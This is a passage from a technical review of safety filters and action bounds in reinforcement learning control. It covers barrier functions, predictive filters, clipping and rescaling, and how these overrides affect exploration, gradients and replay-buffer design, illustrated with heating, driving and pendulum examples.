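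The model's average error is also not a reliable measure of its quality. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by holding one random action for an entire episode, the model predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well. They concluded that varied data matters more than a low average error. Dalal and colleagues learned their model from data, so Bouvier and colleagues go too far in objecting that safety layers need a precise model of the robot to be known in advance. However, a guarantee of safety would still require a limit on the model's error.

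### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the fixed margin with a condition that restricts how fast the system may approach danger. The designer chooses a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, every action must satisfy

$$h(f(s, a)) - h(s) \ge -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$ and $\alpha(h) \le h$. If $\alpha(h) = h/2$, the system may use up at most half of its remaining margin in each step, so the margin never becomes negative. The filter applies the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition.

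Suppose a room has an upper limit of 24 °C, and full heating warms it by 0.4 °C per step with nothing else affecting its temperature. The margin is $h = 24 - T$. At 23.4 °C the margin is 0.6 °C and the barrier condition lets the room warm by half of that, 0.3 °C, which caps the heating at 75%. At 23.8 °C the cap is 25%, and at 24 °C it is zero. Di Natale and colleagues' rule would still allow full power at 24 °C. The barrier condition can act earlier because it accounts for how much each action warms the room.

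A barrier function is valid only if some available action satisfies the condition in every safe state. If the sun warms this room by 0.1 °C per step, the heating has to be off at 23.8 °C, and at any higher temperature even turning it off violates the condition. The function is then no longer valid, and no other choice of $h$ will guarantee the limit either, because no heater setting can stop the sun from warming the room. For the braking car, the distance to the line minus the stopping distance is a valid barrier function, but the distance to the line alone is not. The main difficulty with the method is finding $h$, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as hard in general for nonlinear systems. The functions people do find usually certify only part of the true safe set, so the filter also forbids some harmless actions. Running the filter takes little computation, and with one action and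 a linear condition it reduces to clipping.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes the largest safe set directly. It starts from the states that violate a constraint and works backwards to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The standard method uses a grid. With 100 values per variable, a system with four variables has 100 million grid points, and each additional variable multiplies that number by 100.

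### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids computing the whole set. At every step it checks whether the system could still reach safety after the proposed action. Formally, it looks for a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ that solves

$$\min \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \quad s_i \in C, \quad s_N \in S_f,$$

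starting from the present state $s_0$. The terminal set $S_f$ is a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, it can contain just the states in which the car is standing still before the line. If the proposed action can begin a plan that ends in $S_f$, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that allows such a plan.

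Suppose the car is 16 m from the line at 10 m/s, updates its action every half second, and its network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². After one step the car would be travelling at 11 m/s with 10.75 m left, and it would need 12.1 m to stop. The filter therefore reduces the acceleration to about 0.87 m/s², the most that still lets the car stop in time by braking fully from the next step on. The filter is again applying an upper bound to the action, but it calculates this bound from a plan.

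The filter needs a model of the system, the constraints and a control-invariant terminal set. It also needs time to solve an optimization problem at each step. With a linear model and linear constraints, this problem is a standard quadratic program, but with a nonlinear model it is harder and may have several local solutions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that state estimation, constraint checking and communication must all finish before the same control deadline.

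A filter that finds no solution still has to send a command. In the version that the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, the controller continues with the plan from the previous step, which already leads to the terminal set. This works as long as the model was right. If an unexpected disturbance makes that plan unsafe too, designers can use soft constraints, which permit a violation but penalise its size. They can also allow for disturbances from the start by tightening the constraints inside the plan, so that the real system stays within the true limits even when it drifts from the prediction.

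Model predictive shielding simplifies the search by simulating one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, after the proposed action. If the backup would keep the system safe, the proposed action goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over. This needs no optimisation, but it rejects actions from which only a better policy could recover safely.

### Bounds calculated in advance or learned from data

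Schäfer and colleagues use model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions with a model, to compute before training which combinations of state and action are safe. During training and use, a filter moves any proposed action to the nearest safe one in this stored set. For a single action whose safe values form an unbroken range, the stored set is a lower and an upper bound for each state, and the filter is hard action saturation. They tested the method on a laboratory machine with one moving axis. Because the heavy calculation happens offline, the method suits machines that need new commands very often. However, the engineer must have a mathematical model before training starts, and the safety guarantee holds for the real machine only as far as that model is accurate.

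*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a ready-made model. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, starts from a definition of failure and some initial data. It fits several models to the data and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A second neural network then learns, entirely in simulation, to set limits that keep the system away from both failures and situations where the models disagree. The controller collects new data on the real task within these limits. This data makes the models reliable in more situations, so the next round of training can loosen the limits.

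For a single action, the second network's output is effectively a number between −1 and 1. Its sign determines whether it sets a lower or an upper bound, and its size determines how tight the bound is. An output of −0.25 gives an upper bound of 0.5, and an output of −0.75 gives an upper bound of −0.5. In this case, Dyna-SAuR learns the quantity that designers write by hand in the 2022 papers.

The tests used a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target near its limits, and a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six actions. Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of three other learning methods. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of ten runs. That is impressive for a method that starts with so little knowledge, but even one failure shows that the limits don't guarantee safety, and Eisele and colleagues don't claim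 that they do. Because the disturbances in their theory can be arbitrarily large, they define safety as a high probability of avoiding failure for a limited time. They also state that safety carries over to the real system only where the learned model is accurate. The region where the models were reliable grew less for the walker than for the cart.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to estimate whether the system will stay safe over a fixed number of steps, and builds a filter from the estimates. This method also replaces hand-written constraints with a prediction that may be wrong.

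POLICEd RL builds the safeguard into the policy. Bouvier and colleagues surround the forbidden region with a buffer and force the network to be affine there, meaning that its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. Inside the buffer, the policy must keep the state from getting any closer to the forbidden region. Because the policy is affine, engineers can verify this by checking only the corners of the buffer, rather than the infinitely many states a general neural network would require, with an allowance for how far the system itself departs from affine behaviour. They can estimate that allowance by running the system, without knowing its equations.

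The guarantee applies to deterministic systems and only after training has produced a policy that passes the check. Before that, the robot can still enter the forbidden region, so the method doesn't replace an override during exploration. After training, the network runs without a filter or extra calculation. Bouvier and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation on a pendulum and a robot arm with seven joints.

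The original method covers only constraints of relative degree 1, which excludes a position limit for a machine controlled by force. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) extended it in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, using the buffer to absorb momentum before the system reaches the limit. They tested the extended method on a pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

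## How does the override change what the agent explores?

A learning agent produces its own training data. Every action it tries goes into the replay buffer together with the state that follows, so an override that changes the action also changes what the agent can learn from. Clipping reduces the variety of actions the agent tries in any one state and, over a whole episode, keeps it away from some states.

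### Tries pile up at the bound

Suppose the bedroom is at 24.25 °C and the heating rule, with $m$ = 0 and $n$ = 0.5, caps the action at 0.5, or 75% power. The network outputs 0.6, and the exploration noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2. Without the cap, the agent would try many power levels on either side of 80%. With it, every proposal above 0.5 becomes exactly 0.5. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of tries that end up at the cap is

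$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a_{\max}(s) - \pi(s)}{\sigma}\right) = 1 - \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.69.$$

About 69% of the tries are therefore the same action. The share depends on where the network's output lies relative to the cap:

| Network's output | Tries at exactly 0.5 | Standard deviation of the applied action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 0.08 |
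| 0.7 | 84% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 0.02 |

The agent tries each power level below the cap as often as it would without the override. Clipping turns every try above the cap into a try at the cap, so the agent collects plenty of data on 75% power and none on anything higher, as the designer intended. These repeated tries at the cap become a problem if the best action is well below the cap and the network's output is well above it. With an output of 0.9, fewer than 1% of tries fall below 0.4, so the agent seldom learns that less heat would be enough. At 24.5 °C the cap falls to the lower bound, which leaves only one action, so exploration stops.

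A network's output can stay outside the action limits even after long training. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, with each muscle command clipped to between 0 and 1. They used PPO, which draws each action from a normal distribution around the network's output. After training, about 88% of the commands were exactly 0 or 1. About 82% of the network's outputs were outside the limits, so clipping would have moved them to a limit even without noise. If every output had been in the middle of the range, the noise alone would still have put about 76% of the commands at a limit. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), about 73% of a trained PPO policy's sampled actions in one recorded run were out of range.

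Clipping was not the only cause of the pile-up at the limits. PPO often includes a bonus for keeping the distribution wide, and He and colleagues found that it matters whether the program calculates this bonus before or after applying the limits. When they replaced clipping with a smooth curve but left the bonus as it was, 71% of the commands were still within 5% of a limit. Calculating the bonus on the applied action reduced this to 19%. The legs walked well with most of their muscles at the limits, so a pile-up does not necessarily mean a bad controller. All of these limits were the same in every state, and limits that change with the state could behave differently.

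De Cooman and colleagues avoid the pile-up by drawing the noisy action from a normal distribution truncated at −1 and 1, then rescaling it to the current bounds, so no single action receives the excess probability. However, the rescaling also reduces exploration. With linear rescaling and bounds of −1 and 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.15 at most. With bounds of −1 and −0.5, it shrinks to 0.05 because the range is a quarter of the original.

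### The pruned decision problem

Researchers usually describe a control task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and rewards. Action bounds remove some of the actions, and with them some of the transitions between states. De Cooman and colleagues call the result a pruned process. In one state of their example, actions between 0 and 0.4 can trigger one transition, and actions between 0.2 and 1 can trigger another. Bounds of 0.4 and 0.8 remove the first transition and keep the second. If no other route leads to the first transition's destination, the agent can no longer reach that state or any state that it could reach only through it.

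Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put the pruning in the environment instead of the policy. If $\varphi(s, a)$ is the action that the override applies when the agent proposes $a$, the agent faces a new process with

$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \varphi(s, a)), \qquad r_\varphi(s, a) = r(s, \varphi(s, a)).$$

The agent can still propose any action, but different proposals can have the same effect. With a cap of 0.5, proposals of 0.6 and 1 both result in 75% power. The agent still faces an ordinary decision process, so any algorithm guaranteed to converge on such processes also converges here. Oh and colleagues prove this for episodes that start inside the largest control-invariant safe set, with an override that blocks only actions leading out of it. The proof doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns.

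The argument for pruning exploration predates deep reinforcement learning controllers. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) observed that an agent exploring at random spends much of its time in regions no good policy would enter, and that an agent without prior knowledge must visit a harmful state before it can label it as harmful. They call a state known if the agent has stored an experience within a set distance of it. An override keeps this known region small, which saves time but leaves the agent with no experience of the states outside it.

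The size of the explored region depends on whether anything besides the action can change the system's state. In the bedroom, the rule prevents the heater from ever running at 26 °C, but the sun can still warm the room to that temperature. The agent therefore collects some data on overheated rooms, all of it with the heating off.

The pendulum experiment shows this partial pruning. De Cooman and colleagues used one set of bounds to push the pendulum away from its right-hand side, which made most of that side rarely visited but still reachable. They recorded the angle and speed at every step of the test episodes at the end of training. The ordinary agent used both sides about equally. The agent with bounds entered the lower right only at high speed, during the swing-up. It was in the upper right only at low speed, because some episodes started there and it had to move away.

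### How much faster the agents learn

Di Natale and colleagues compared untrained agents on the same three winter days. The ordinary agent overheated the bedroom, while agents with the rule kept it at an acceptable temperature. Because the agents were untrained, the improvement came entirely from the rule.

The fastest agent with the rule needed 29 simulated days of data to match two conventional on-off controllers, while the ordinary agents needed roughly 200. Learning was faster with a smaller $n$, which makes the rule take over closer to the comfort limits. The inner margin $m$ made little difference.

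The study appears to have trained only one agent for each of the eight settings of the rule, plus two ordinary agents, so chance could account for part of any single comparison. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the results improved steadily as $n$ got smaller.

The comparison also favours the rule in two ways. First, the rule stayed on during the tests and the target was a thermostat's performance, so an agent with a thermostat-like rule started with part of the behaviour it needed. Second, the training update penalised the network for proposing actions outside the bounds. Di Natale and colleagues also tried putting this penalty in the reward instead, and those agents were at best twice as fast as the ordinary ones. They did not train an agent with clipping but no penalty. The sevenfold gain is therefore the effect of the whole method, and the study doesn't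 show how much of it comes from better exploration.

The highway study is stronger, with ten runs for each version of the driver. De Cooman and colleagues tested the drivers throughout training, on drives of up to 5,000 steps that ended early if there was a crash. Drivers with bounds had no crashes in any of these tests, even at the start of training, while the ordinary drivers never stopped crashing entirely. The drivers with bounds converged after about 200,000 training steps and the ordinary drivers after about 800,000. The tests left out exploration noise, so the zero-crash result doesn't cover the training drives, which included the noise, although the bounds applied there too.

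On the lunar lander, where most of the ordinary agent's early landings failed, agents with bounds scored higher from the start. They also converged sooner with two of the three rescaling formulas, but with the third, the early lead brought no lasting benefit.

On the pendulum, bounds that helped with balancing gave higher returns early in training but did not speed up convergence. All the agents solved the task in under 50,000 steps. De Cooman and colleagues explain that the ordinary agent learned so quickly that there was little time to save, while the agents with bounds first had to learn what their outputs did. They had to learn this because rescaling gives the same output a different torque whenever the bounds move.

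### When pruning helps

If an ordinary agent learns nothing from a fraction $q$ of its steps, leaving those steps out speeds up learning by a factor of at most $1/(1-q)$. This would explain the fourfold gain on the highway only if at least three quarters of the ordinary driver's steps were useless. Part of the gain probably comes from the braking rule taking over much of the job of avoiding crashes, which the ordinary driver has to learn in addition to getting through traffic efficiently.

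Oh and colleagues found that the gain varies between tasks even with the same override. They trained a simulated car five times with each method. Their most reliable override worked like model predictive shielding, with a safe stop as the backup. In one task, the car got more reward for driving fast around a circle enclosed by walls, and agents with this override learned much faster than ordinary ones. In another, the car had to reach a fixed goal without hitting pillars or walls, and the gain was small. They suggest that the reward for speed in the first task leads an unprotected car to hit the wall, while the direct route to the goal in the second is often clear. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the pendulum, where after a bad move the agent loses only the time it takes to swing up again.

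Experiments in *Excluding the Irrelevant* allow a closer look, because they report what share of all actions the limits allowed. There were ten runs per method, and an ordinary PPO agent served as the comparison:

| Task | Average share of actions allowed | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | learned much more slowly |
| Stabilise a drone in two dimensions | 28% | learned more slowly; 3 of 10 runs failed |
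| Stabilise a drone in three dimensions | 25% | learned nothing useful |

The researchers expect the gain may shrink as the share of allowed actions grows, and the two drone tasks and the obstacle task are consistent with that. But the allowed share can't be the whole explanation, because the gain in the obstacle task was large even though the limits removed only 30% of the actions. An obstacle always blocked the direct path in that task, and hitting it carried a 100-point penalty, so the forbidden actions were both tempting and likely to lose many points.

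Ending the episode after a forbidden action can keep an agent from learning, as happened in a fourth task with a two-legged walker. The walker's motors had a limit on their combined output, and any action above it ended the episode at once. More than 92% of all possible actions were above the limit. The ordinary agent's episodes ended early so often that it never learned to walk, while agents that could choose only allowed actions did. The ordinary agent also learned to walk once the researchers removed the limit, which shows that the constant restarts had been preventing it from learning.

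A method that needs fewer training steps can still take more computing time. In the walker task, the rescaling methods took 1.6 to 2.7 times as long as ordinary training, and drawing actions from a distribution cut off at the limits took about 170 times as long. The extra time comes from handling limits that link several components of the action, whereas an interval for a single action needs only a few operations.

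At the other extreme, an override may have almost no harmful exploration to prevent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) includes a pursuit game in which the override barely improved learning. It often blocked no moves, and when it did block one, an equally good move was usually available. The moves it blocked seldom led to a collision, so an agent without the override lost little by making them.

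### Does the agent ever learn to recover?

An agent can't learn to escape from states that an override keeps it from entering. This common objection to overrides applies to states from which a good controller could still recover. It doesn't apply to states that are already failures, where the agent doesn't need experience, just as a driver doesn't need practice at driving after a crash.

In the bedroom, the rule turns the heating off at 26 °C, so the network doesn't need to have learned how to recover as long as the rule stays on. After a reckless cut-in on the highway, the network still has to choose a speed below the reduced bound and a position within the permitted part of the road, and it may have almost no experience of such a tight gap. The objection is therefore strongest when a disturbance takes the system into unfamiliar states and the rule still leaves important choices to the network.

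*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a direct test in a game in which two snakes compete for apples. The override blocked moves that were too likely to end in a collision. Every 10,000 training steps, the researchers switched it off and let each agent play 1,000 games. The agent that had trained without the override avoided collisions better than all those that had trained with it, including those that lost 100 points for every blocked move. The researchers suspect that this penalty is harder to learn from because it falls on a move that might lead to a collision later, rather than on the move that causes one. The experiment supports the objection, at least for agents that must eventually operate without the override.

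One remedy is to let the agent learn from the override's recoveries. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that took over whenever the body's height or tilt left a safe region. Over ten runs per robot, this cut falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with ordinary PPO. But the agent didn't learn to recover just from having the controller, so Daneshmand and colleagues also trained it to imitate the controller's actions in successful recoveries. Imitation raised the final reward substantially on two of the robots and lowered it slightly on the third. It helped most on the robot with the weakest recovery controller, where 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall.

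Daneshmand and colleagues also widened the safe region steadily during training. The agent gradually took over states that the recovery controller had handled at first, so it could try its own actions there once it was more competent. A designer could do the same with hard saturation by starting with tight bounds and loosening them, as long as the loosest bounds were still safe. The fall counts assume that a recovery controller already exists, so they don't include the experience needed to train it. Daneshmand and colleagues had trained one for each robot beforehand in simulation, starting it from widely varied positions.

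Learned safety filters have a similar gap in their training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained only on the actions of a cautious policy. It evaluates those actions well, but a filter has to evaluate the riskier actions that the main controller proposes, and the critic had few of these in its training data. Collecting risky data once may not be enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* explains that failures become rare in the data as the policy improves, and a network that predicts safety can then forget earlier failures. The paper's method keeps unsafe experiences in a separate replay buffer and continues to train on them.

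Eisele and colleagues supply the missing experience in simulation. They start many of the limit-setting network's training episodes close to failure, in states from which the system can still recover. Failures in simulation damage nothing, but the simulator is learned from data, and real data from states near failure is scarce.

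## How can an agent learn when its actions are overwritten?

An agent learns by moving its output slightly up or down, toward whichever side the critic rates more highly. When the output is out of bounds, clipping cancels the effect of these small changes. If heating is capped at 0.5, for example, outputs of 0.7 and 0.9 produce the same reward, so an agent that outputs 0.9 gets no signal to lower its output.

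This matters if the best action lies well inside the bounds, or if someone later switches the override off. Otherwise the heater still gets the right command.

### The gradient of a clipped action

TD3, which trained the agents for both the bedroom and the highway, adjusts the actor's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the critic's estimate $Q(s, a)$. If the calculation includes the override, the chain rule gives

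$$\nabla_\theta Q = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{clip}(\pi)}{\partial \pi} \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s).$$

The first factor is the critic's slope, which measures how much better a slightly higher action would be. The middle factor is 1 inside the bounds and 0 outside them, and the last describes how the output depends on the weights. The product is therefore zero for a clipped action. The output for that state can still change, because updates from other states change the weights they all share, but those updates aren't based on which action would be better in this state.

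When several proposed actions lead to the same applied action, the agent can't tell them apart. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They study overrides that move an action with several components to the nearest point of a convex allowed set. Such an override cancels only the part of a change in the proposed action that is perpendicular to the boundary. For example, a drone that asks for too much total thrust can still learn how to divide the thrust between its rotors. At a corner, where two limits meet, the override cancels more of the change. If the action has only one component, such as heating power, the override cancels every change beyond the bound.

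Algorithms that train a noisy policy, such as PPO, do slightly better because some of their proposals land inside the bounds, where different actions have different results. If the critic's slope is roughly constant, the average gradient shrinks in proportion to the share of proposals that stay in bounds. An agent whose average proposal is slightly out of bounds can therefore learn to return, but one whose average is far outside hardly learns at all.

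### What to store in the replay buffer

Suppose the network proposes 0.9, the override applies 0.5, and the reward is −0.3. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four ways of recording such a step. With a penalty equal to the squared correction, here $0.4^2 = 0.16$, they look like this:

| What the program records | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.9 | −0.3 |
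| Proposed action with a penalty | 0.9 | −0.46 |
| Applied action | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Both, as two separate entries | 0.9 and 0.5 | −0.46 and −0.3 |

If the buffer holds proposed actions and there is no penalty, the critic estimates the value of requesting a given power. Every request above the cap has the same result, so an accurate critic is flat there and gives the actor no gradient to follow. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic. An inaccurate critic can be more useful, because a neural network tends to round off the corner where the flat part begins, which leaves some slope beyond it.

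Even with this rounding, an agent can fail to learn. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs that stalled completely behind a safety filter. In one of them, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. The estimate was flat even across actions that the filter didn't change. According to the paper, this can happen when the filter merges much of the range early in training, because the critic then learns to ignore the action.

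If the buffer holds applied actions instead, the critic estimates the value of the heating power itself. It then has no data above the cap in this state, so it extrapolates from lower powers and cooler rooms. If its estimate rises up to 0.5, it will probably keep rising beyond that, which pushes the actor's output further above the cap. Clipping the output before passing it to the critic prevents this but makes the gradient zero again.

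An agent can learn from either the action it proposed or the action the override applied, provided the rest of the algorithm matches that choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the applied action because the critic otherwise credits results to actions that never happened. This overstates the problem, since the proposed action did lead to the result through the override, and Oh and colleagues' convergence proof covers this kind of process.

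The critic's target is the easiest part to get wrong. It adds the reward to the critic's own estimate for the next state and next action. If the buffer holds applied actions, the program must clip the next action too. Otherwise the target includes an estimate for an action that could never reach the heater. Clipping to an interval takes almost no time, but the Koopman paper's filter would have had to solve an optimisation problem for every target action, which made training about six times slower.

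Whether the agent should learn from the proposed action or the applied one also depends on the algorithm. PPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, learn from recent actions and use the probability that the policy gave each one. The proposed action suits these algorithms better because an applied action at the bound came from the override, not the policy. TD3 can learn from actions chosen by any source, so it can use applied actions.

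If the agent is penalised for corrections, the program should store the proposed action, because the size of the penalty depends on it. If the program stored the applied action instead, identical entries would carry different penalties, and the critic could only learn their average. Eisele and colleagues therefore store the proposed action for training the controller. They store the applied action in a separate buffer for training their model of the machine, because the model must predict the effect of the command the machine received.

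### A correction penalty in the reward

The most common remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever the override steps in:

$$r_{\text{penalised}} = r - w\,(a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{applied}})^2.$$

The weight $w$ scales the penalty for a correction. With $w = 1$ and a cap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.16 for proposing 0.9 but only 0.04 for proposing 0.7. The critic's estimate now falls as the proposal moves further out of bounds, so its gradient points back toward the cap. Eisele and colleagues subtract the distance itself instead of its square, which penalizes small corrections relatively more. For an overshoot of 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 instead of 0.0025.

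In principle, the penalty doesn't change which behaviour is best. Any policy that relies on clipping can be replaced by one that proposes the clipped actions directly, which controls the heater identically and incurs no penalty. In practice, the proposals are noisy. If the best action is the cap and the policy centres its proposals there, half of them exceed it and are penalised. An algorithm that optimises the noisy policy, such as A2C, may then learn to stay well below the cap even though more heat would be better.

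The penalty also takes time to work, because the critic has to learn it before the actor can respond. Since the critic estimates the return, its estimate also includes the penalties for corrections expected in later steps. This can help the agent avoid situations where the override will have to act, but a heavily weighted penalty can obscure the comfort and energy terms the critic is supposed to learn.

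### A penalty on the actor alone

Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning (ERL)*, an earlier version of the bedroom study, leave the reward alone and put the penalty in the actor's training objective. For the states in each batch, the actor maximises the average of

$$Q(s, \pi_\theta(s)) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big(\pi_\theta(s) - a(s)\big)^2,$$

where $a(s)$ is the clipped action and $\lambda$ is the weight. The program passes the network's raw output to the critic, so the critic's slope still counts outside the bounds. The critic itself never learns about the penalty and continues to estimate only comfort and energy.

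Above the upper bound, the clipped action stays at $a_{\max}$, so the penalty pulls the output back with a strength of $\lambda\,(\pi - a_{\max})$. The critic's slope $q$ may push it outward. The output settles where the two balance:

$$q - \lambda\,(\pi - a_{\max}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi - a_{\max} = \frac{q}{\lambda}.$$

If the slope is 5 and $\lambda$ is 100, the output settles 0.05 above the bound. With a cap of 0.5, the trained network outputs 0.55, or 77.5% power, and the override reduces this to 75%. The policy therefore remains slightly saturated however long it trains, but this does not affect the room.

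If the slope points inward instead, the critic and the penalty push the output in the same direction. Once the output is inside the bounds, the penalty disappears and the agent learns as usual. The method therefore helps an agent that would otherwise be stuck at 0.9 when the best action is 0, provided the critic's extrapolation points the right way.

The overshoot of 0.05 depends on which action the replay buffer stores. Di Natale and colleagues define the stored action as the one applied to the room, so the critic's slope beyond the cap is an extrapolation. A strong penalty keeps the output close to the bound, where the extrapolation is short and less likely to be badly wrong. If the buffer stored proposed actions instead, an accurate critic would be flat beyond the cap, and the output would settle on the bound.

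Di Natale and colleagues suggest gradually reducing $\lambda$ later in training to give the policy more freedom. According to the formula, this would also let the output drift further beyond the bound. With the same slope of 5, a $\lambda$ of 10 would allow a drift of 0.5.

### Should the program recompute the clipped action?

The paper is ambiguous about where $a(s)$ comes from. It describes $a(s)$ as the action that was "applied to the environment" and takes it from a batch of stored steps, which suggests that the program reads an old action from the buffer. But in the derivation that follows, $a(s)$ is a function of the network's current weights, which makes sense only if the program computes it by clipping the network's current output.

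If the program recomputes the action, clipping leaves an allowed output unchanged, so there is no penalty. Di Natale and colleagues claim this property, writing that the ordinary gradient applies as long as the action respects the bounds.

If the program reads the action from the buffer, the penalty also acts on allowed outputs. Suppose the room is at 22 °C, where the network may use the full range. The network used to output 0.6 in this state, but the critic's slope is now −5, which favours less heat. With $\lambda = 100$, the output would settle at 0.55, only 0.05 below the old action, no matter how far away the best action was. New actions would enter the buffer and slowly shift the average, but the agent would spend much of its training imitating its past actions, including their exploration noise.

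Recomputing is therefore the safer reading for anyone reproducing the method. It needs only the stored state, because the bounds can be calculated from the temperature and the comfort limits. The program should also leave out the noise when it recomputes. The paper's derivation does this implicitly, since whether an action counts as saturated depends only on the network's output.

### Why the reward penalty was fragile in the bedroom

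Di Natale and colleagues also trained four agents with the same squared penalty in the reward. Three of them did better than the two ordinary agents. The agent with $m = 0$ and $n = 0.25$ reached a best average reward of −2.37, the highest of any agent in the study. The best agent with the actor penalty reached −2.46, and the ordinary agents reached −2.64 and −2.75.

The agent with the tightest rule, $n = 0.1$, reached at best −3.69 in 500 simulated days, well short of the −2.95 that the conventional on-off controllers achieved. With the actor penalty, the same rule gave one of the best results. The later version of the study, *Computationally Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used a weight of 100 for the actor penalty but only 10 for the reward penalty, because larger values made training unstable.

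The paper doesn't diagnose the failure, but a possible cause is that the out-of-bounds penalty is much larger than the discomfort penalty and starts abruptly. Suppose the room is 0.1 °C above its limit, which gives a discomfort penalty of 0.1 points. With $n = 0.1$, the rule already forces the heating off, so a network that outputs full power is 2 units out of bounds. At a weight of 10, the penalty for this is $\frac{10}{2} \times 2^2 = 20$ points, or 200 times the discomfort penalty. At the comfort limit, 0.1 °C lower, the same output has no penalty. The critic has to fit this jump and spread its effects over all the earlier states that lead to it. An actor penalty has the same jump, but the critic doesn't have to fit it.

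The way the program stored its data may also have contributed. If it recorded applied actions for these agents too, the critic could not connect a penalty to the proposal that caused it, and would undervalue actions at the bound. The study apparently used one run per setting, so it shows that a reward penalty can fail where an actor penalty works, but not how often this happens.

### Rescaling the output

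De Cooman and colleagues avoid aliasing altogether by giving every output its own action. The linear version of their rescaling formula turns the network's output $\tilde a$ into

$$a = a_{\min}(s) + \frac{a_{\max}(s) - a_{\min}(s)}{2}\,(\tilde a + 1).$$

An output of −1 gives the lower bound, 1 gives the upper bound, and 0 gives the middle. The slope of this function is half the width of the allowed interval. With bounds of −1 and −0.5, the slope is 0.25, so the learning signal is weaker than usual but still has the correct sign. The signal is zero only when the two bounds are equal, which leaves a single allowed action.

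The buffer stores $\tilde a$, so the agent treats the rescaling as part of the environment. A correction penalty is unnecessary because the network can't output an out-of-bounds action.

The price, as on the pendulum, is that the meaning of an output changes with the state. Take the heating rule with $m = 0$ and $n = 0.5$, and suppose that the best plan is to hold the heater at 25% power while the room warms slightly:

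| Room temperature | Output needed for 25% power | Power from a constant output of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 24.0 °C | −0.5 | 50% |
| 24.25 °C | −0.33 | 37.5% |
| 24.4 °C | 0.39 | 18% |

With rescaling, the network has to raise its output sharply over less than half a degree to keep the heater steady, whereas with clipping it could output −0.5 throughout. The advantage of rescaling, shown in the last column, is that the heater runs less as the room gets too warm even if the network's output doesn't depend on the temperature. Rescaling therefore makes it easy for the network to follow the designer's rule and harder for it to do anything else.

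De Cooman and colleagues also offer formulas with an anchor, a fixed action that an output of 0 always produces. For example, zero torque can stay at zero torque while the bounds move, which helps if the system needs a stable resting point. The simplest version joins two straight lines at the anchor $a_0$:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_0 + (a_0 - a_{\min}(s))\,\tilde a & \text{if } \tilde a < 0,\\ a_0 + (a_{\max}(s) - a_0)\,\tilde a & \text{if } \tilde a \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

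With bounds of −2 and 5 and an anchor of 0, an output of 0 gives an action of 0, whereas the linear formula would give 1.5. A hyperbolic version removes the kink where the two lines meet. The same anchor has to lie within the bounds in every state, so this method can't be used with the heating rule, which forces the action to −1 in a hot room and to 1 in a cold one.

Rescaling doesn't remove every weak gradient. De Cooman and colleagues keep the output between −1 and 1 with a hyperbolic tangent, whose slope at an output of 0.95 is only about a tenth of its maximum. If the best action is at the bound, the network's output approaches it more and more slowly and never reaches it.

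De Cooman and colleagues leave open a variant that makes rescaling part of the policy and stores the rescaled action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that storing the transformed action makes learning inconsistent, because rescaling alters nearly every action whenever the bounds are tighter than the full range. The warning applies if the algorithm treats the stored action as the network's raw output. Their variant would avoid the inconsistency by sending the gradient through the rescaling formula and converting the probabilities to match.

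### Override in the environment or in the policy

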